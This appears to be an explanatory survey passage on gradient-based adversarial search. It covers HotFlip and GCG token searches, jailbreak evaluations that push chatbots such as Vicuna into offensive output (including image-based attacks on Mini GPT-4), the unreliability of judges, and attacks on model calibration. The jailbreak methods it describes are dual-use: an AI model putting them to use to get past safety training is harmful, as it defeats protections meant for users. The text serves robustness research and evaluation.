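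## What changes when the input is text?

Gradient-based search also works on text, but it is slower and much less reliable than on images. A tester can change a pixel's value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can change a word only by replacing it with another. The tester can still use the gradient to predict which replacements will work, but these predictions are often wrong, so the tester has to run the model on many candidates. Failures are also harder to define and recognise because a language model outputs free text instead of a label.

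### Replacing a token is a jump

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It returns a probability for each token that could come next, and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. To compute these probabilities, the model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers learned during training. The later steps are as smooth as those of an image classifier, so backpropagation can compute a slope for every number in every embedding.

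But the tester can't follow those slopes as PGD does. A small step moves a token's embedding to a point that matches no token, so the result can't be entered as text. Rounding to the nearest token usually gives back the original token, and a step long enough to reach a different one may leave the region where the slope is accurate.

Text also lacks a natural perturbation budget. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel changes by 3%, but changing one word of a film review can reverse its meaning, in which case the model's answer should change too.

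### One gradient, 640,000 estimates

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient without leaving the set of real texts. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token at that position is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same result as looking the token up, but unlike a lookup, multiplication can be differentiated, so backpropagation gives a slope for every entry, including the zeros.

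Swapping token a for token b at position i changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is the difference between their slopes:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ib}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ia}} = g_i \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

Here g_i is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i, and e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the current token is at (1, 0) and the candidate is at (0, 3). The estimated change in loss is 0.5 × (−1) − 0.2 × 3 = −1.1, so the swap should lower the loss by 1.1.

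With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible swaps. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every swap, while measuring the effects exactly would take 640,000 forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues first used the method on single characters, where there are far fewer options. Their target was a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. The search could change up to 10% of a story's characters, and it recomputed the gradient after each change because the estimates assume that the rest of the text stays the same. On more than 90% of stories, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with a confidence of at least 0.9. People's median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.5% on the original stories to 85.7% on the altered ones.

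Two kinds of training made the classifier more resistant to the search. Training on stories with real character changes cut the attack success rate from 98% to 69%. Training on embeddings shifted by a small amount, as one would for images, cut it only to 87%.

Swapping whole words was harder. To preserve the meaning of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. With one or two such swaps, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

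### Why the estimate is often wrong

The gradient-based estimate of how a token swap changes the loss extends a straight line from the current token to another that may be far away. Suppose an embedding is a single number z, the loss is (z − 1)², and the current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at 3, the estimate is a fall of 6, which is impossible because the loss can't go below zero. The loss actually rises by 3. The best choice is a token at 1, which brings the loss to zero, but its estimated fall is only 2, so it ranks below the token at 3. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to find tokens that models handle badly, makes the same criticism of existing searches, noting that a linear approximation is most accurate close to its starting point.

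Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much the gradient helps. They took 300 passages of ordinary text, chose 30% of the positions at random and replaced the tokens there to make the passage as hard as possible for a model to predict. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the results were:

| Tokens at the chosen positions | Average loss |
|---|---|
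| Original text | 3.92 |
| Random replacements | 8.52 |
| The gradient's top choice | 8.91 |
| Best of the gradient's top 50, checked by forward passes | 11.03 |
| Best of the gradient's top 100, checked by forward passes | 11.65 |

The gradient's top choice was barely better than a random token, even though the search kept it only if it raised the loss. Most of the improvement came when the search used forward passes to check 50 candidates. Chan and colleagues didn't check 50 random tokens this way, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the gradient's shortlist and how much from trying more tokens. Still, the 50-candidate search beat random replacement on all six models they tested, at both 30% and 5% of positions.

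Random changes also do much more damage to text than to images. On GPT-2, random tokens increased the loss by about 65% as much as the 50-candidate search did. In the linear cat classifier, the corresponding figure was less than 2%. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure, since a random token is itself hard to predict and so raises the loss directly.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the estimate while searching for text that strongly activates features inside Google's Gemma 2 2B model, to learn what those features respond to. For 50 features, they sampled swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and recorded which swaps increased the activation. Tokens near the bottom of this shortlist produced improvements almost as often as tokens near the top, though those near the top accounted for more of the total gain. The gradient also underestimated the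 gain from many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

This makes the estimate look worse than it is. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the shortlist was already the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the ones with better estimates did produce more improvements. The gradient is useful for narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist, but not for choosing the best token from it.

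An alternative is to let the embedding move freely and return to real tokens later. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) does this to reconstruct a text from a model's internal values. For each position, the method adjusts a free embedding by gradient descent, then runs the model on candidate tokens before choosing one. It reports the chosen token's error separately, because a close match between a free embedding and the target does not show how well any real token will match.

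### Greedy coordinate gradient

The standard search for language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It treats the gradient as a filter and leaves the decision to forward passes. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the one-hot gradient for the current text.
2. Use the estimates to make a shortlist of promising tokens for each position.
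3. Draw a batch of single swaps at random from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on every candidate text and keep the one with the best loss.

With its usual settings, GCG takes 500 steps and evaluates 512 candidates at each. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations for language models, that this takes 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for a single test case. If forward and backward passes count equally, that is about 6,400 times as many passes as a 20-step PGD search on a picture, and each pass usually runs through a much larger network. The backward passes, which compute the gradients, make up only 0.2% of the total. Even with this many forward passes, each step checks fewer than one in a thousand of the 640,000 swaps. Beyer and colleagues add that GCG often succeeds in far fewer than the default 500 steps.

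The outcome of a text search also depends on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting text, the best and worst results typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation known for that feature. But Mądry and colleagues' image searches reached peaks of very similar height from 100,000 starts. A few restarts are therefore much less reassuring for text than for images.

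### A test with known solutions

In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) reported in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that they had tried to make chatbots produce offensive language. They used two searches, each of which could choose 30 tokens. ARCA replaces tokens one at a time with the help of gradients, while GBDA adjusts a probability for every token at every position and then draws a text. Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such language, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in about 1%. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak, so the researchers also tested whether the searches of the time could find failures already known to exist.

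To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that had solutions, using the same reasoning as the binarization test for image classifiers. They used GPT-2, a small model, because finding the solutions took an enormous number of runs. They took short passages from Wikipedia and placed other tokens in front of them, trying every possible combination or, where there were too many, a million random ones. For each combination, they recorded how GPT-2 continued the passage.

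Some passages nearly always have the same continuation. For example, a famous person's first name is almost always followed by the surname, whatever comes before it. But a few of the combinations made GPT-2 continue differently. The researchers chose continuations that occurred about once in a million combinations, then tested whether the search could find any combination that produced the chosen one. Brute force had already found at least one, so whenever the search found none, it had missed a combination that existed.

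The researchers built eight sets of cases, in which the search controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They also repeated the test with more tokens than the known solution needed, which gave the search more ways to succeed. The table shows the share of cases solved, averaged over the eight sets.

| Tokens allowed, relative to the known solution | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
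| 2 times | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times the tokens, the better method failed in more than two thirds of cases. GCG normally uses 256,000 runs. If one combination in a million works, that many random tries would solve a case about 23% of the time. ARCA solved only 11.1% of cases under the same token limit, although it may have used fewer runs.

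The low success rates against Vicuna were therefore weak evidence about whether Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues stressed that the two methods worked well on the easier tasks they were designed for. The result applies only to those two methods and to GPT-2, and Carlini and colleagues didn't test GCG.

### The same models with pictures

Carlini and colleagues then tested four models that accept pictures as well as text. These models convert the picture into embeddings, which a language model processes along with the user's words. The tester can therefore compute a gradient back to the pixels and use ordinary PGD. The search started from a picture of random noise and took at most 500 steps. It produced the targeted offensive output in every case on all four models.

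The attack had no real limit on how far it could change the image, so its 100% success rate isn't comparable with rates measured under a budget such as 8/255. The changes were still small, averaging between 0.86 and 3.91 in ℓ2 norm depending on the model.

Mini GPT-4, one of the picture-reading systems, uses Vicuna as its language model and leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged. The text searches had almost always failed on Vicuna, but the picture search always succeeded on Mini GPT-4, so Vicuna can be made to fail. This doesn't prove that a text would have the same effect, because a picture can produce embeddings that no token has. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would succeed too, and GCG's later results have largely supported them.

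### A target that stands in for failure

For a language model, the failure of interest is often a property of a whole response, such as whether it is harmful. Like a wrong label, that property has no slope, and checking it also means generating the response one token at a time. Testers therefore choose a fixed opening for the response and search for an input that makes this opening likely. If the opening consists of tokens t₁ to t_T, the surrogate objective is to minimise

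$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p\big(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}\big)$$

The model can compute all these probabilities in one forward pass. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model had begun with harmful text, it usually continued in the same way. But the surrogate can mislead. In one exception, Vicuna produced the offensive phrase, followed by a statement that it was joking and had been designed to be polite.

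These tests can also make a model look more robust than it is. Beyer and colleagues note that most of the fixed openings follow one rigid template. A model that would naturally agree in different words is harder to push into that template. Developers can make this worse by training a defence on the same openings that the tests use. R2D2, a model trained this way against GCG, also resisted other searches that aimed at the standard openings. It remained vulnerable to an attack that relies much less on a fixed opening, in which another language model rewrites the request.

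Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem of inconsistent losses in image defences, where a better loss didn't always mean a stronger attack. Beyer and colleagues urge researchers to optimise more directly for real failures, but accept that a fully consistent loss may not be feasible for models that generate text.

The choice of objective matters even when a solution is known to exist. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) studies how to reconstruct the exact input that produced a given output. Its experiments indicate that an objective based only on the words the model wrote may carry too little information to recover that input. An objective that also uses the model's scores for the tokens it could have written gives the search more information.

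Small details of the setup can also change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in several reasonable configurations, varying the conversation format, the numerical precision and the tokens the search could use. The measured success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Small test sets add uncertainty. If a search succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

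### Who decides whether the search succeeded?

A wrong label is easy to confirm, but deciding whether a language model's response is harmful requires reading it. Searches produce too many responses for people to read, so most evaluators use another language model, known as a judge.

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between the judges' verdicts differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% between models. The choice of judge alone can therefore make a model or an attack rank higher.

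*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, compared automated judges with people. The researchers ran five kinds of attack, including GCG, on four open models and collected responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these responses from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, they rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful.

The researchers next tested four other judges on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless according to the human ratings. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

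The comparison with a coin flip covers only responses that one judge had already flagged, because people rated no others. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly, so accuracy over all responses would be higher. But evaluators count the flagged responses as successful attacks, so any that were flagged wrongly inflate the attack success rate.

These errors inflate success rates most for searches that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, and an attack counts as successful if any of its 10,000 attempts is flagged. The chance of at least one false flag is then above 99.99%, even if the model never fails. One attack in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the researchers' highlighted example, it had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

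Among the responses that people rated, those from late in a search were not consistently more harmful than those from early on. Further optimisation apparently improved the surrogate objective without bringing the search closer to the failure that the objective was meant to represent.

Human ratings are only a partial remedy, because harm has no exact definition. The audit's raters judged whether each response was an attempt to comply, not whether it would work in practice. An evaluator concerned with real danger might count fewer responses as harmful. The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request before declaring success, and correcting the success rate for the share of flags that people confirm.

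### Is it any better than random search?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider these problems fundamental. Their paper, *Position*, argues that research on attacks and defences for language models is making no progress. They point out that for image classifiers, the goal was clear, the allowed changes had a limit, and following the gradient found the worst cases better than people could. With language models, nobody can write the goal as a formal loss. Even when researchers substitute a simple target, they must search through a practically unlimited number of discrete inputs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation over text is "extremely inefficient and close to random search", and that the best attacks now often come from human experts.

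If they are right, evaluators can no longer measure a model's worst-case behaviour by optimisation, and developers can't easily test a defence against a strong search designed for it. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to understand robustness should return to narrow, precisely defined problems. They also discuss the opposing view that researchers deliberately moved from toy problems to real ones, and could still impose artificial limits, such as changes to a fixed number of words, if they wanted to.

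The description "close to random search" fits a search that takes the token the gradient ranks highest. That token did little better than a random one in Chan and colleagues' experiment. The description fits GCG less well, because GCG uses the gradient to narrow the vocabulary to better candidates and then uses forward passes to choose among them. Human attackers' success doesn't prove that GCG is close to random either. Some of their advantage may come from a better objective, since they aim directly at a harmful response while the search aims at a fixed opening.

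Rando and colleagues' argument also depends on how good the search algorithms are, and these keep improving. *Claudini* (2026) reports that algorithms written by AI agents reached about ten times lower loss than tuned versions of earlier ones on a benchmark where the goal is to make a model output randomly chosen tokens. Measuring success on this task doesn't require a judge, so the improvement can't come from a judge's mistakes. The earlier algorithms, even when tuned, had missed much better inputs.

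## What can gradient search show about calibration?

Gradient search can show whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy after someone alters the inputs. It can't show whether they match on ordinary inputs, because the search changes the distribution of inputs.

### Why a confident error proves little

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets one in a hundred of its 99%-confidence predictions wrong. If an evaluator collects only those errors, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the collection is 0.99, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

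To show that the classifier is overconfident, the evaluator has to count errors on inputs chosen without looking at the answers. Finding 30 errors in 1,000 random predictions at 99% confidence would be strong evidence, because a calibrated classifier would make about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. None of those errors would show overconfidence by itself.

An evaluator who keeps only the inputs on which a search succeeded makes the same mistake. Accuracy on those inputs is zero by definition, so the ECE equals the average confidence. With ten labels, the ECE cannot be zero, because the most likely label always has a probability of at least 10%.

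A fairer test is to alter every picture in a test set, keep all the results, and compute the ECE over the whole set. If the ECE was low before the search and is high afterwards, the model's calibration does not hold for pictures altered in this way. How much this matters depends on whether anyone is likely to alter the inputs like that.

Like an estimate of robust accuracy, the ECE that the search finds is only a bound, and the worst ECE possible within the budget may be higher.

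### Confident errors on altered and meaningless pictures

The first evidence of confident errors came from searches for inputs that models would mislabel. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues recorded how confident several classifiers were on images they misclassified after the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) altered them. The perturbation budget was 0.25 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

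| Classifier and pictures | Share wrong | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow linear classifier, digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network, digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Deep network with adversarial training, digits | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Deep network, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network, digits | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The deep digit network may have been well calibrated on ordinary digits, but it was badly calibrated on the altered ones. It labelled only 10.6% of them correctly, while its average confidence on them must have been at least 88%. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so here it was at least 0.77. Adversarial training made errors much rarer, but the network was still highly confident in those that remained.

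The radial basis function network was the exception. It responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned reference point, so its confidence dropped from 60.6% on ordinary digits to almost nothing on the altered ones it got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such networks generalise poorly, and that deeper versions were hard to train.

Also in 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced pictures that people could not recognise but that leading networks labelled with near certainty. They called these "fooling images" and presented them at a conference the following year. They made many of them with an evolutionary algorithm, which changed pictures at random and kept the variants that raised the network's confidence.

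Goodfellow and colleagues replied that such an elaborate search was unnecessary. They gave a network trained to recognize digits 10,000 pictures of pure random noise, and it gave 98.35% of them a label with more than 50% probability. Its average confidence in those labels was 92.8%. Random noise rarely exposes a failure close to ordinary pictures, but it nearly always does far from them.

The gradient was still useful for obtaining a particular label. A CIFAR-10 network didn't label any of the noise images that fooled it as an airplane. After one gradient step towards "airplane", it gave that label to 24.7% of them, and the success rate averaged over all ten labels was 75.3%. A digit network trained to stop giving confident labels to pure noise learned to do so perfectly, but noise with one FGSM step added still fooled it.

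In 2019 Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that this overconfidence follows from the structure of networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). If we multiply an input by an ever larger number α, it eventually enters and stays in a region where the network is linear, so every logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose there are two labels, and one's logit grows by 2 for each unit of α while the other's grows by 1.5. The gap between them is then 0.5α plus a constant. If the constant is zero, the network's confidence is 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Under mild conditions, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction.

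Dividing the logits by a fixed number, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only makes this happen farther from the data. But the theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the data, and pixel values have a fixed range, so it doesn't prove that a network will be overconfident on any picture a camera could take.

Noise pictures also have no correct label, so a classifier that must choose one of ten labels can't be right about them. They test whether its confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs. Such a fall is desirable, but it differs from calibration on the inputs the classifier is meant to handle.

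### Changing the confidence without changing the label

A search can also target confidence directly without changing any predicted label. Accuracy then stays the same, so any change in the ECE comes from confidence alone.

Take 100 predictions, all at 0.9 confidence, of which 90 are correct. The ECE is zero. Now suppose a search moves the 90 correct predictions to 0.5 and the 10 wrong ones to 0.99. The correct group has a gap of 0.5 and the wrong group a gap of 0.99, so

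$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.9 \times |1 - 0.5| + 0.1 \times |0 - 0.99| = 0.549$$

The classifier is still right 90 times out of 100, but a user who trusts only its ten most confident predictions now gets ten wrong answers.

| Confidence after the search | 90 correct predictions | 10 wrong predictions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Everything raised | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Everything lowered | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
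| Correct lowered, wrong raised | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

An accurate classifier can't become very overconfident, because even 100% confidence would be only slightly above its accuracy. It can become much more underconfident. The most damaging search requires knowing which predictions are correct. A tester has the true labels, but a real attacker may have to guess them, for example with another model.

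### One step is enough to scramble the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced a gradient search of this kind, which they call ACE, for "attack on confidence estimation". It needs only one gradient per picture:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted label.
2. If the prediction is correct, change every input value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, change every value in the direction that raises it.
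3. If the predicted label changes, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If nothing works, return the original picture.

Small changes are enough because the search only has to make wrong predictions more confident than correct ones, which it can do without changing any picture's predicted label.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested this on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. In their black-box setting, the tester sees only the target model's labels, so the search takes its gradients from ten stand-in networks. The table shows the results for EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier whose accuracy stayed at 77.67% throughout. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, with 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others. Lower scores are better. The last column shows the error rate among the predictions a user accepts, averaged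 over every possible confidence threshold.

| Budget ε | Brier score | Average error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.322 | 6.9% |
| 0.0005 | 0.342 | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.470 | 18.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.585 | 30.1% |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the average error rate would be about 22%, the same as the model's overall error rate. At the largest budget, then, a user would have done better choosing predictions at random than by confidence.

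With the model's own gradients, a budget of 0.005 was enough to make nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions wrong. That is less than a sixth of 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

More elaborate confidence measures gave only partial protection. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped, and averaging more networks helped further, but the search still did serious damage. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested SelectiveNet, which has a separate output that decides whether to accept a prediction. In one version, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when the search targeted that output. Targeting the ordinary label probability instead was slightly more effective, raising the error rate to 8.29%.

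With a single step, a budget of 0.005 did more harm than one of 0.05 for some models, and for users who accept most predictions. The larger step probably went too far along a direction that was accurate only near the original picture. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using many smaller steps instead, as in projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured the effect on ECE and used searches with many steps. Their underconfidence attack narrows the lead of the predicted label k over its closest rival, while their overconfidence attack raises its probability towards 1:

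$$\text{underconfidence: } \min\Big(p_k - \max_{j \ne k} p_j\Big), \qquad \text{overconfidence: } \min\,(1 - p_k)$$

Both attacks reject any change that would alter the predicted label. The maximum miscalibration attack applies the first to correct predictions and the second to wrong ones, as in the last row of the worked example. A fourth attack picks a random target confidence for each picture and moves the prediction towards it. The resulting scores look more plausible but carry little information.

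The researchers prove that the ECE can't exceed 1 − q/K under such attacks, where q is the model's accuracy and K is the number of labels. At 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.55 with two labels and 0.91 with ten. To reach the limit, a search would have to lower the model's confidence to 1/K on every correct prediction and raise it to 100% on every wrong one.

Each attack was run with two kinds of search, PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack. The budget was 0.05, or about 13/255. The table shows the ECE of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 (88.1% accuracy) and on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs (96.6% accuracy).

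| Attack | CIFAR-100, Square Attack | CIFAR-100, PGD | Caltech-101, Square Attack | Caltech-101, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.213 | 0.361 | 0.388 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.187 | 0.397 | 0.375 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.187 | 0.344 | 0.353 |

The overconfidence attack harmed calibration the least, as the worked example suggests. On Caltech-101, it even improved calibration because the network had been slightly underconfident.

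The gradient search, PGD, was much weaker than the random search, Square Attack, on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the rule against changing the predicted label. The gradient steps that lower confidence fastest also tend to push an image across the decision boundary, and the search must then reject them. The team had to apply only a random part of each step for the search to make any progress. PGD also had just ten steps, while Square Attack could try up to 1,000 changes.

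Since the black-box search did better, the PGD search was probably poor. An evaluator who ran only PGD would have reported an ECE of about 0.2 under attack, even though changes within the same budget can produce an ECE of at least 0.6. Halving the step near the boundary, as Galil and El-Yaniv do, might have wasted fewer steps.

On CIFAR-100, Square Attack also needed far fewer tries to lower a confidence of about 90% by ten points than to raise it by ten, with averages of 8.5 and 36.5 tries. Part of this difference comes from the confidence scale. With two labels, going from 90% to 80% changes the gap between their logits by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4.

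Programs that detect altered pictures were less accurate against these attacks than against standard ones. One detector was 98% accurate at distinguishing unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures from those altered by the standard Square Attack. Its accuracy was only 65.5% with the maximum miscalibration version.

### Do recalibration and adversarial training help?

The standard way to fix poor calibration is to adjust a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the logits by one number, which the developer chooses to give the best fit on held-out pictures. Obadinma and colleagues tested this and other defences against the maximum miscalibration attack, using Square Attack. These are some of the results for CIFAR-100:

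| Network | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| With temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| With spline recalibration | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| With PGD adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| With training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| With compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| A leading robust network from RobustBench | 69.0% | 0.137 | 0.248 |

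Temperature scaling and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve from old confidence to new, improved calibration on ordinary pictures but did not help against the attack. Both methods learn how confidence relates to accuracy on ordinary pictures, and that relationship doesn't hold under the attack. In the worked example, the attack reverses the relationship, so predictions with 0.99 confidence are always wrong and those with 0.5 confidence are always right.

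Compression scaling, the researchers' own method, had the lowest ECE after the attack. It maps every confidence into the top three or four of 15 bins, so the model never reports less than about 80% or 73%, respectively. With a floor of 80% and an accuracy of 88%, no attack that preserves labels could raise the ECE above about 0.30. A model that always reported 88% would have an ECE near zero before and after any such attack, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which predictions to trust. A low ECE under attack is therefore a poor goal by itself, and evaluators also need a measure of how well confidence ranks predictions, such as the error rate among the most confident ones.

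Adversarial training helped somewhat in this test but lowered accuracy by nine points. Galil and El-Yaniv, however, report that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their search.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed comparison. All its searches use cross-entropy as the objective and keep the predicted label fixed. Some raise the model's confidence in its prediction, some lower it, and others raise the loss on the true label, which lowers confidence in correct predictions and tends to raise it in wrong ones. The ECE figures below use bins with equal numbers of predictions. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

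| Search | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.207 | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Lower confidence in the prediction | 0.119 | 0.256 | 0.252 | 0.135 |
| Raise confidence in the prediction | 0.052 | 0.119 | 0.237 | 0.009 |
| Raise the loss on the true label | 0.188 | 0.235 | 0.472 | 0.116 |

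On ImageNet, adversarial training reduced the worst ECE from 0.472 to 0.135. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a higher ECE before any attack than the ordinary network had under the worst attack. A search that raised the adversarially trained network's confidence almost halved its ECE, which shows that it was underconfident. Attacks increased its ECE by at most 0.05, so an evaluator who looked only at that change would have rated the network as robust despite its poor calibration.

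### Certified calibration

These searches give only a lower bound on how bad calibration can get, so Emde and colleagues also looked for an upper bound. They start from two certificates for each prediction, both of which randomised smoothing can supply. One guarantees that no change within an ℓ2 radius R alters the label, and the other guarantees that the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

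The worst Brier score then follows directly. They use a simpler version of the score, the average of (c − z)², where z is the confidence and c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Labels can't change, so each prediction does the most harm at one end of its range. Correct predictions go to l and wrong ones to u:

$$\text{worst Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Big)$$

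Suppose two correct predictions have confidences of 0.85 and 0.65, and a wrong one has 0.60. Their Brier score is 0.17. If the certificates allow the correct ones to fall to 0.70 and 0.50 and the wrong one to rise to 0.75, a search within the radius can raise the score to at most (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.5625)/3, or 0.30. The real worst case may be lower, because the certified ranges can be wider than the ranges actual pictures produce.

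The ECE is harder to bound because errors can cancel within a bin. For example, a single bin might hold 60 correct and 40 wrong predictions whose confidences can all vary between 0.62 and 0.68. Moving the correct ones to 0.62 and the wrong ones to 0.68 gives the worst Brier score, but the ECE is only 0.044 because the average confidence is 0.644 and the accuracy is 0.6. Moving all of them to 0.68 gives a better Brier score but a higher ECE of 0.08. With several bins, a small shift can also move a prediction into another bin and change which errors cancel.

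Emde and colleagues therefore treat the problem as assigning predictions to bins. Variables record each prediction's bin and confidence, and constraints keep the confidence within both the certified range and the bin's limits. An optimisation program then searches for the assignment with the highest ECE. It isn't guaranteed to find the maximum, so they call the result an approximate certified calibration error. Unlike the Brier bound, which is proven, this figure is an estimate. The true worst case could be higher if the program missed an assignment with a higher ECE, or lower if the certified ranges are too wide.

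Plain gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the ECE found errors up to about 0.2 lower than the assignment method did, so gradient search again underestimated how badly calibration could fail. At large radii, the methods gave nearly the same results.

The approximate bound can also guide training. Emde and colleagues took adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and trained them further on changes chosen to damage calibration. The table compares the best-calibrated networks among those with nearly the highest certified accuracy, which is the share of pictures whose label is both correct and certified.

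| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Approximate worst ECE, adversarial training | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The extra training helped mainly at larger radii, and its effect on ImageNet was marginal. Even after this training, the bound was too loose to be reassuring. A radius of 0.20 allows a change of less than 1/255 to every colour value, yet the worst ECE within that radius could be about 0.27. The bound also covers only predictions whose labels have certificates, and fewer do as the radius grows.

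### Confidence that a language model states in words

A language model can report confidence in its answer, for example by writing "B, 80%". Users can read this number even without access to the model's probabilities. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested whether small changes to the text could lower the reported confidence. Their main models were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both far behind current ones. The questions covered medicine, law and general knowledge.

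None of the study's main methods used gradients. Some replaced words with synonyms, introduced typing errors, or swapped and removed words. Others used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate texts and keeps those that lower the stated confidence most. Two of the methods chose which words to change by removing each word in turn and measuring how the stated confidence changed. This resembles finite differences and takes one model run per word.

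Gradients were a poor fit for the task. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and a program then reads the stated number from the text, so the number has no gradient. Outside testers also cannot access the weights of GPT-3.5-turbo. With an open model, a tester could use the probability of writing a lower number as a surrogate objective, but the search would face the usual difficulties of choosing tokens.

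The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%, and in some settings they changed every answer that had been correct. Most of the defences tested were ineffective or made things worse. The study shows that stated confidence is unstable under changes that are supposed to preserve meaning, at least for these older models.

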